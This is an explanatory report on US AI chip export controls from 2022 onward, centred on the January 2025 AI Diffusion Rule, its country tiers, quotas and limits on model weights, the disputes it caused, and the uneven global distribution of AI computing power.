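# US AI Chip Export Controls, the AI Diffusion Rule and Unequal Access to AI

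## Chip controls from 2022 to 2024 and the unequal spread of computing power

US export controls on AI chips forbid sellers to send advanced processors to certain countries or buyers without the government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls began in October 2022 as a measure against China, and a year later BIS extended them to more than forty other countries. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have extended licensing to the whole world and capped the computing power most countries could import. The government said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. The stated purpose of the controls has always been security. But most countries have hardly any of these chips, and a country without them cannot build much AI of its own, so the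 controls have also become part of an argument about who gets to share in the technology.

### Owning, renting and using

AI runs on compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, usually by the thousand in data centres. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and again each time somebody asks the finished model a question. Data and algorithms matter too, but they can be sent abroad over the internet, whereas chips are physical goods that pass through customs, so governments have some hope of controlling them.

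A country can get access to AI in three ways. It can own chips, or have firms on its soil that do, which costs the most and gives the most control. Its developers can rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, sometimes in a data centre on another continent, and train their own models for as long as the company and its government allow. Or its people can use somebody else's finished model over the internet, as ChatGPT users do, with no chips and no say in how the model works. Ownership is not obviously the best option. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty over it.

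The controls of 2022 to 2024 restricted the movement of chips, so they mainly affected who could own them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, noted in April 2026 that US rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power outside China, subject to limits on its use and a check against sanctions lists.

### How a chip licence works

A dealer who wants to sell Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, to a data centre in Kazakhstan first checks whether the chip exceeds the performance limits on BIS's control list, which it does. The dealer then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the relevant ones are D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile proliferation and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Kazakhstan is in D:1, so the sale needs a licence. The dealer must also check who owns the buyer, because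 a firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country gets the strictest treatment wherever it operates. BIS then decides on the application, starting from a published presumption of approval or denial. Some sales need no individual licence because they qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions.

The controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore relies on "foreign direct product" rules, under which the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they were made with American technology, software or tools. Each rule covers only a specific combination of items, destinations,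 buyers or uses, as BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. For example, one of them covers an H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to Kazakhstan.

BIS measures the chip itself by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers the chip operates on

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 comes to about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. (If the results differ, the highest one counts.)

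### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The first rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Sellers needed a licence to send them to China. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment, which China could otherwise have used to make the chips itself. BIS argued that such chips would help China design weapons, modernise its army and run mass surveillance.

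The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, and Nvidia soon had two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough by itself. To stop buyers from wiring together many small chips, BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and controlled any data centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered data centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could send these lower-tier chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and it did not object. Nvidia's next chip for China,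 the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

The same rule extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for close partners such as Israel that also appear in the more trusted groups of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS justified the extension by the risk that chips sold to these countries would be diverted to China. The rule also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia now needed a licence for chips that a Malaysian company could buy freely.

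Two smaller changes followed in 2024. In October BIS opened its validated end user programme to data centres. An operator in a country such as the United Arab Emirates could now pass one review of its security, customers and foreign ties, then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Data centres in arms-embargoed countries could not apply. In December BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Sellers now needed a licence to send this memory to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries if its bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Two of the three leading makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so this control also depended on American authority over foreign-made goods.

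At the end of 2024 the position for an H100 was as follows.

| Destination | Where this applied | Licence? | BIS's presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries (D:5) and Macau | China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Iraq, Myanmar, Cambodia, Venezuela, Cuba, and some African states such as Sudan, Libya and DR Congo | Yes | Denial |
| Other countries in D:1 and D:4 | The Gulf monarchies, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Central Asia, the Caucasus, Mongolia, Vietnam, Laos | Yes | Approval, unless the buyer's parent is in the row above |
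| Everywhere else | Nearly all of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, most of Latin America, most of sub-Saharan Africa | No, unless the buyer's parent is in the first row | Denial for those buyers |

The last row includes most of the world's poorer countries. A seller could ship H100s to a local company in Nigeria, Kenya, Bolivia or Bangladesh without a BIS licence.

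### Where the computing power is

No official statistics record where the world's AI chips are. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* points out that governments treat the chips as a strategic asset but do not systematically track them. Researchers therefore count what they can find evidence of.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, used the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to record which chips customers could rent in October 2023. It counted these by "region", a cluster of data centres near a named city. Thirty countries had at least one region with AI chips. Of the 101 such regions, China had 27 and the United States 22, but the American regions had much better chips. Eight of the nine regions offering the H100 were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. The paper calls countries with chips suited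 to training models the Compute North, and countries with older chips, more useful for running models, the Compute South. Most countries had no regions with AI chips, and the paper calls them the Compute Desert.

This census counts each region once, whether it holds a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and all private clusters. People interviewed for the study thought that American regions probably held more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so a count of chips would likely have shown a wider gap.

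The Oxford group's 2025 follow-up covered nine providers and found 132 hubs with AI chips. The hubs were in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, and only 24 of those countries had hardware for training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies owned 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

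The newest estimate of where AI chips have gone, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), combines customs data with figures for China's own production. It places 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China and some 18% elsewhere. The American share seems to be growing, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports from the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that it reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips. Smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate equal to roughly a third of all the compute there.

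*The Rise of Sovereign AI* gives a more lopsided figure, with the United States and China holding 90% of frontier computing power. The report is an index of government AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its figure comes from Epoch data of June 2025 and matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of 500 large systems up to March 2025 in which the United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. A count of large systems tends to miss countries that own chips in small batches, so the customs figure is probably the better guide to the rest of the world.

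Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chip purchases. Some of this compute is located outside the United States, where local developers can rent it but do not control it.

The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its computing power. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, with more in Russia than in Japan. It warns that these counts reflect neither size nor computing capacity.

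### Why it is there

Export controls are the obvious explanation for China's lack of advanced chips, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues accept it. The Chinese clouds in their census ran mostly on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017 that falls below the control thresholds, and offered no H100s. Domestic chips have not made up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and attributes Huawei's limited production largely to the US controls.

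That explanation does not apply to Brazil or South Africa, which also had only V100s in 2023. Cost is a large part of the reason there. The world's biggest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware, and according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the hardware cost of leading systems has doubled every year. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) dates sub-Saharan Africa's first government-backed compute projects, in Ghana and South Africa, to the first half of 2026. A shared facility at the University of Cape Town has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, roughly 1/1,700 of the cost of Colossus's hardware.

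The United Arab Emirates has gained far more AI computing power than poor states such as Kenya, although sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the Emirates since 2023 and none to ship them to Kenya. The Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the government AI investment that CNAS has tracked outside the United States and China. These totals overstate what exists because they mix announcements with money already spent, but one project in Abu Dhabi already runs more than 4,000 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips.

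The need for electricity adds to the problem of money. Colossus drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and by the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York state. In 2022 roughly 600 million Africans had no electricity. Investors also consider taxes and how soon a site can open, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* includes both in its financial model of data centre location.

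Demand and skills then reinforce the uneven distribution of chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that cloud companies put their newest chips near the first customers for training, who were mostly in the United States, and that economies of scale kept later investment there. Few cloud customers anywhere train advanced models, so a provider in a small market has little reason to stock the best hardware. Developers who want it can rent it abroad, which keeps local demand weak, or move there. ITPro reports that developing countries are already losing talented developers to places with more compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also consider whether new chips just reach distant markets later. If that were the main cause, the gap should be closing by now, but Epoch's figures show the American share rising.

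Finally, there are not enough chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes production as the binding constraint on new capacity in 2026, since factories take years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity doubles every nine months and demand still exceeds it, at prices of tens of thousands of dollars a chip. A university ordering fifty chips is therefore unlikely to compete well with Microsoft for supply.

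US export licensing was not the main reason that places such as Nairobi and Lagos lacked AI chips. The Oxford census dates from October 2023, and the wider licence requirement took effect on 17 November. Until then, sellers needed licences only for China and a few states under sanctions or special restrictions, and most other countries still had no AI chips for rent. Controls could in principle also hurt countries that were not on any list. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that smaller firms, unsure what the law required, would "over-comply" and refuse legitimate sales, and some probably did.

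## The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its limits on each country

At the start of January 2025, a local company in Brazil, India or Kenya could buy as many H100s as it could pay for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office, that would have changed this. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and its exceptions and quotas determined who could get chips and how many. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The next administration abandoned it that month, so sellers never had to apply its limits.

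The rule covered the same chips as the strictest tier of the 2023 controls. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards any quota (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025).

### BIS's reasons

BIS gave three reasons for regulating the spread of advanced AI everywhere, but only one, the risk of theft and diversion, favoured restriction. Any powerful model or large stock of chips held abroad might end up in China, and BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS thought the risk was smaller, but not zero, in an allied country with good export controls.

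The other two reasons favoured exports. BIS expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American companies would miss and to bring its benefits to more people, but only if they could get large quantities of chips. It also wanted the United States to keep its lead in the industry, and American developers might need to build clusters and store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

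BIS tried to reconcile these aims by controlling quantity. Its earlier rules rested on the view that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military. In most other countries, the concern was clusters big enough to train one of the most advanced models, not small numbers of chips. So the rule left small purchases almost unrestricted and required more vetting for larger ones.

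### The 18 partners

Eighteen partners kept nearly free access. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These partners and the United States are the listed countries. BIS required each partner to have government measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States and its allies.

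The second criterion is vague, and the rule contains no country-by-country assessment. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. It excluded Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Greece, although all are in NATO. It also excluded Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and India. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), one thing the excluded countries had in common was that the US government believed they had not adopted chip controls like its own.

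Buyers in listed countries still had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from elsewhere, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The exception for listed countries also depended on ownership, so a Singaporean company's data centre in Germany could not use it. The presumption of denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries did not change.

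### Four routes for everyone else

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* puts the number of remaining countries, the middle tier, at about 150. These countries could get chips for their data centres by four main routes. Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counted against the country allocation? |
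|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to double with government assurances | About 50,000, or up to 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end users | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company per country | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Global validated end users | 7% of the company's own compute in any one middle-tier country, 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company | No |

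The last column is important because the country allocation limited only chips that arrived under ordinary licences, not all the chips a country could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives the example of a company whose licensed chips count against its host country's allocation until it becomes a national validated end user and gets an allocation of its own. An analysis by Covington, another law firm, confirms that small orders did not count towards the country's allocation either.

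**Small orders.** A buyer could receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if it certified that it was within the limit and the exporter sent BIS the certificate. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were this small. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its quota by creating subsidiaries, but unrelated buyers each had their own. Ten unrelated buyers ordering the maximum for three years would have received 51,000 H100s in total, slightly more than the whole country allocation, and none of those chips would have counted against it. The exception's main limitation was that it did not cover sales through distributors, from which a university might well buy its servers.

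**Ordinary licences.** For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the total it had licensed for the country reached 790 million TPP, and refuse applications after that. The allocation covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so a country that used it up in 2025 would get nothing more by this route until 2028 at the earliest. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Applicants needed a purchase order, and a licence generally lasted one year, which would have made it harder to reserve part of a country's allocation without using it. BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100% if its government promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests. BIS created a list for such countries, but it was empty when the rule came out.

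A data centre company headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau could apply for **national validated end user** status, separately for each country. Several companies could hold this status in the same country, each with its own cap, so three could in principle have installed a total of 960,000 H100s there by 2027.

Approval would have been difficult. Applicants had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, build server rooms without windows, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. They had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, give BIS a list of customers, and show they could prove the chips had not left the country, for example by timing the machines' replies to a signal from a nearby server. One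 passage of the rule also required the applicant's government to have an agreement with Washington, while another provided only that US officials might seek assurances. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, thought approval implausible for an Indian company without such an agreement. They also expected smaller Indian operators to struggle with the security standards, which are routine for the big American cloud companies.

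A company from a listed country could instead become a **global validated end user**, which gave it a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in listed countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The law firm Gibson Dunn could find no precedent in US export rules for restricting where companies locate their computing power.

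Under the rule, an American company with one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 (7%) in any one of them, such as Malaysia. To place another 7,000 in Malaysia, it would have needed to own 100,000 more chips in total and keep the other 93,000 elsewhere. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the 7% limit.

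Even so, one foreign company's 70,000 chips would have exceeded the 50,000 that all of Malaysia's unvalidated buyers could have imported under ordinary licences in three years. Five such companies could have brought in 350,000. A middle-tier country could therefore have hosted a great deal of computing power under the rule, but foreign companies would have owned much of it and rented it to local developers. CSIS expected delays in approving national applicants to increase the foreign share further, because a data centre owner with loans to repay would rather lease to an American cloud company than wait with empty racks.

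### A lag of about twelve months

To set the caps for national validated end users, BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models and how fast that size would grow. It then set the caps "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" that estimate. The caps rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that, levelling off in 2027.

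The world's largest clusters give a rough check on the schedule. Sahu and Rao put xAI's Colossus at 100,000 H100s in January 2025. A national validated end user could have reached that number in the last quarter of the year, so on that comparison BIS's estimate looks about right. By March, however, Colossus had 200,000 chips. If those count as H100s, the schedule would not have allowed a national validated end user to match them until the third quarter of 2026, about sixteen months later.

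BIS argued that the delay would give time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the largest clusters and most advanced models spread around the world. This is a serious argument if the newest models are the dangerous ones. But it means that the lag was deliberate, and a company in a middle-tier country could meet all of BIS's requirements and still be a generation behind. Validated companies of either kind also needed special permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the listed countries, however many chips they had there.

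### India and Iceland

India and Iceland were both middle-tier countries, so each had an allocation of 50,000 H100s. That is one chip for every eight Icelanders and one for roughly every 28,000 Indians. BIS did not adjust the allocations for population, economic size or existing plans.

The cap of 50,000 H100s was too high to constrain most countries. CSIS estimates that this many chips would cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the University of Cape Town's $4.2 million infrastructure grant would buy at most about 170, about a tenth of the annual limit for a single buyer under the small-order exception. Even the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission was aiming for only 10,000 to 18,000 chips, according to Sahu and Rao.

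The Indian conglomerate Reliance had much bigger plans, having announced a three-gigawatt data centre campus in Gujarat. With as many chips per megawatt as Colossus, the campus would hold two million chips, forty times India's allocation. Reliance could have applied to become a national validated end user, but even the 2027 cap of 320,000 H100s would have filled less than a sixth of the site.

CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, followed by India. Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among the largest tenants. The limits also threatened plans in Indonesia, Brazil and the Gulf states. But small buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, because they had needed a licence for any advanced chip and the rule would have let them use the small-order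 exception.

CSIS also warned that the caps would shrink as chips improved, with 50,000 H100s becoming about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. This is slightly misleading, since 22,000 B200s do the same amount of arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. The allocation would still have shrunk relative to the largest clusters, because it was fixed for three years while they kept growing.

Defenders of the rule argued that it affected only a handful of countries, few of which were ever serious contenders in AI. CSIS replied that telling a country it is unlikely to win is different from forbidding it to try. That is a good argument that the rule would cause resentment, and perhaps that it would affect long-run investment, but it does not show that the allocation would have kept chips out of Bolivia or Bangladesh, which were far below the limit. The rule changed nothing for the poor countries that US licensing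 clearly did shut out, which were those under arms embargoes, such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan.

### Closed model weights

The rule also controlled trained models, which no earlier US chip rule had done. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission and remove its safeguards more easily. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model, meaning one with unpublished weights, if training had taken 10^26 or more computational operations, which BIS used as a stand-in for capability. It did not set the threshold lower because models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers.

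Training a model with 10^26 operations would take 50,000 H100s about two months at 40% of the chips' peak speed, and 1,700 H100s nearly five years. Small orders were therefore not a realistic way to train such a model, but a full country allocation in one data centre might have been.

BIS claimed authority over closed model weights above the threshold even when a foreign company had trained them abroad, if the company had used chips subject to US controls. An Indian developer would have needed US permission to send its own model to a partner in Kenya. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this and wondered whether foreign developers would know about the rule.

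Access to model weights depended mainly on where the recipient was headquartered. An American company that met the security conditions could store its best model on its own servers in São Paulo, but an application to send a copy to a Brazilian company in the same city would face a presumption of denial from BIS.

The rule did not control published weights, whatever the size of the model. BIS judged that, for now, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal them. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. Developers could adapt an open model freely if the extra training used less than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

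Developers could therefore avoid the control by publishing their models, and CSIS thought that this would draw middle-tier countries towards open models. It also saw a practical obstacle, because a developer short of chips would have to rent them, and a cloud company could not be sure before training began that the customer would publish the model.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A hospital in Nairobi could still send questions to the most advanced American models, or rent computing power to run an open model, as long as the companies were willing to serve it.

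## The dispute over the rule and its withdrawal in May 2025

BIS accepted public comments on the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, but foreign governments began complaining before then. The strongest complaints came from countries friendly to the United States that were not on the list of 18 partners, although some of them were far below their limits. They objected to the ranking itself, and Poland and Switzerland could not find out the reasons for it.

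### Complaints from governments

On the day BIS issued the rule, the European Commission said in a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament thought that sorting EU countries into tiers threatened the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The Baltic foreign ministers made the same point in a *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*.

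Poland's objections are documented in the most detail. In a letter to the speaker of parliament, the deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski (2025), called Poland's placement "incomprehensible and unacceptable" and said his ministry knew of no prior consultation. The day after the rule came out, Polish officials had met US embassy staff, who could not say which factors had kept Poland off the list. Two days later, American officials suggested that Washington might review the decision, but gave no details. Poland then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council and used it to press the Commission to negotiate for the whole union.

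Yet Standerski also told Polish radio that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, as Notes from Poland (2025) reported. He expected no harm to Polish AI in 2025 or 2026, but he did expect a problem in the long term.

The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, wondered whether the rule was meant for security or "to slow down development in Switzerland", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. By April his officials had hired Akin Gump, one of the biggest lobbying firms in Washington, to help get full access to chips (Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*).

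Israel and Malaysia were more accommodating. According to Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*, Israel's economy ministry said it was developing laws that would meet American standards. The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres* (2025) reported that Malaysia's deputy trade minister promised to talk to the incoming administration and said existing data centres would not suffer. By March, under American pressure over smuggling, Malaysia had formed a task force to tighten its rules on Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025) reported that Indian officials said only that they were "evaluating the impact".

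Gulf and African governments seem to have said little or nothing in public about the rule. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the rule's clarity, because it had spent months negotiating for chips under the older licence requirement. An article on ITWeb Africa urged African countries to keep participating in AI.

### Companies and analysts

Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (The National, 2025). The 7% limit threatened Oracle's plans in Malaysia, and the company's Ken Glueck warned that Washington was probably "handing most of the global AI and GPU market to our Chinese competitors", Globes reported. Microsoft was better placed than most companies to become a global validated end user, but its president, Brad Smith, still complained about caps on "fast-growing and strategically vital markets" (Combs, *Microsoft urges Trump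 to loosen AI chip restrictions for UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2025). The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in its comments to BIS.

The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted the caps would have the "perverse effect" of pushing buyers towards inferior foreign chips, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Brookings agreed, and expected countries such as Brazil, India and Israel to build supply chains outside American jurisdiction. It also thought artificial scarcity would raise chip prices and benefit the few companies with global approval.

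The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) defended the rule's basic design a week before the government abandoned it. It argued that smugglers relocate when controls cover only some regions. After BIS restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smugglers turned up in Southeast Asia, and if BIS restricted Southeast Asia, they would probably move on to India or Latin America. A worldwide system of tiers would at least spare BIS from following them from region to region. Negotiating with each country separately would need far more officials than Washington had, since it took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

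The Carnegie Endowment still wanted large changes. It proposed adding the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, raising India's allocation and dropping the 7% limit, which it thought did little for security. It also wanted BIS to tell countries that they could earn a place in the top tier, partly to reduce the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently. It was stricter than BIS on small orders. Because buyers could use shell organisations to obtain extra quotas, it proposed cutting the licence-free limit from 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, then doubling it annually for three years. The University of Cape Town's grant would buy about 170 H100s, which is below even the reduced limit.

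### Would the rule have entrenched the divide?

Governments mostly complained on behalf of their own countries. The broader claim, that controls of this kind keep poor countries behind, comes mainly from researchers. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) puts it most strongly, arguing that safety through scarcity means "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South, because countries that cannot build their own AI have to rent it from companies in the North. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports similar fears from a two-day workshop of experts in Europe, and attributes the exclusion of smaller economies to the cost of entry and export controls together. Because the workshop recorded expert opinion, it cannot show how much of the exclusion is due to controls and how much to money.

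The claim holds only if advanced AI depends on large clusters, the caps are low enough to constrain the countries in question, the resulting lag persists or grows, and there is no good substitute for American chips.

Large clusters matter for building the most advanced models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites a forecast that training one will cost $1 billion by 2027, more than most research institutions anywhere can afford. A week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong and unusually efficient model with published weights. Rhodium Group thought that R1 dramatically lowered the barrier to the spread of AI. But DeepSeek still relied on American hardware, having trained its models on Nvidia's H800 chips, as CSIS points out. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, told Swissinfo that cheaper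 AI would increase demand for chips.

A country can use AI without training it, and the rule put no new limits on using AI over the internet. In the poorest countries, lack of internet access is the bigger obstacle. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. Cables and cheap phones would help the other 73% more than a larger allocation of chips to their countries.

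Whether the caps would have constrained anyone depends heavily on the country. Poland is a useful case because its minister gave a number. If Poland had started with 5,000 H100s in January 2025, a tenth of its allocation, and doubled its stock every nine months, it would have used up the allocation in the second half of 2027, a few months before the period ended. Doubling every nine months is roughly the pace at which the world's AI computing capacity has been growing. Standerski's prediction that trouble would come only after the first two years looks about right.

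Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, about a fifth of a country's allocation. Its operators told Swissinfo that they had enough chips for now but worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, after the three-year allocation ended. Israel was planning a national supercomputer with 1,000 chips, according to Globes. If those chips were H100s, they would have fitted within a single buyer's licence-free limit.

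India is harder to judge. IANS (2026) reported that the government's IndiaAI Mission had 38,231 chips by March 2026. That is below the allocation of 50,000 H100s, but newer chips use up the allocation faster. A semiconductor executive told Carnegie Endowment (2025) that India could import only about 17,000 next-generation chips, which implies that each counts as roughly three H100s. If even a quarter of the Mission's chips were next-generation, the total would have exceeded the allocation, without counting what private companies wanted to buy. Small orders and validated end users could have brought in more chips, but the cap would probably have constrained India well before 2028.

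The caps would have similarly constrained any country with serious plans for data centres. At the density of xAI's Colossus, 50,000 H100s need only about 75 megawatts. According to CSIS, ByteDance alone expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, and a Brazilian company, Scala, had proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" costing over $90 billion. But CSIS counted only four middle-tier countries with more than a gigawatt of planned AI capacity, and most poor countries had no plans large enough for the caps to block.

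Validated companies could still have built abroad, beyond the country allocations. Brookings objected that each global validated end user would reach its 7% limit in each of three big markets, which would nearly exhaust its 25% and leave most middle-tier countries "out in the cold". This seems to misread the 7% limit, which would have required a company to build in at least four countries to use its full quota. Without the limit, the company could have put its whole 25% in Malaysia.

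The 25% limit is more troubling because BIS set it close to the existing distribution. By the industry figures that CSIS used, more than 75% of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the listed countries. Global validated end users could have kept building in the middle tier as they grew, but they could not have shifted much of their business there. This is the best evidence for the word "entrench", although it applies to countries that would otherwise have attracted a rising share of investment, few of which were poor.

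If the largest clusters double in size every nine months, a company that stays twelve months behind continues to have about 40% of the leader's computing power, although the absolute gap grows. But BIS's schedule stopped rising in 2027. Unless BIS revised it, the same company would have had 16% of the leader's computing power a year later and about 6% the year after that.

The lag could also have grown as middle-tier developers became tied to the American clouds they rented from. CSIS expected this because switching providers means migrating data, rebuilding applications and retraining staff. That is plausible, but cloud customers face those difficulties with or without export controls. By Epoch AI's figures, the American share of the world's AI computing power rose even though Washington never applied the caps, so the divide evidently widened without the rule.

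Chinese chips were a poor substitute for American ones in 2025. Huawei's best had between an eighth and a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's newest, and of 263 AI models with known hardware, only two had used Huawei's chips, according to CSIS. China also needed most of its limited production at home. CSIS thought that middle-tier countries might eventually develop simpler chips together, good enough for ordinary commercial uses, but it did not expect this soon. Critics of the rule sometimes claimed both that it would lock countries into American technology and that it would drive them to China. Both claims can be true only if the countries are locked in first and later find a way out.

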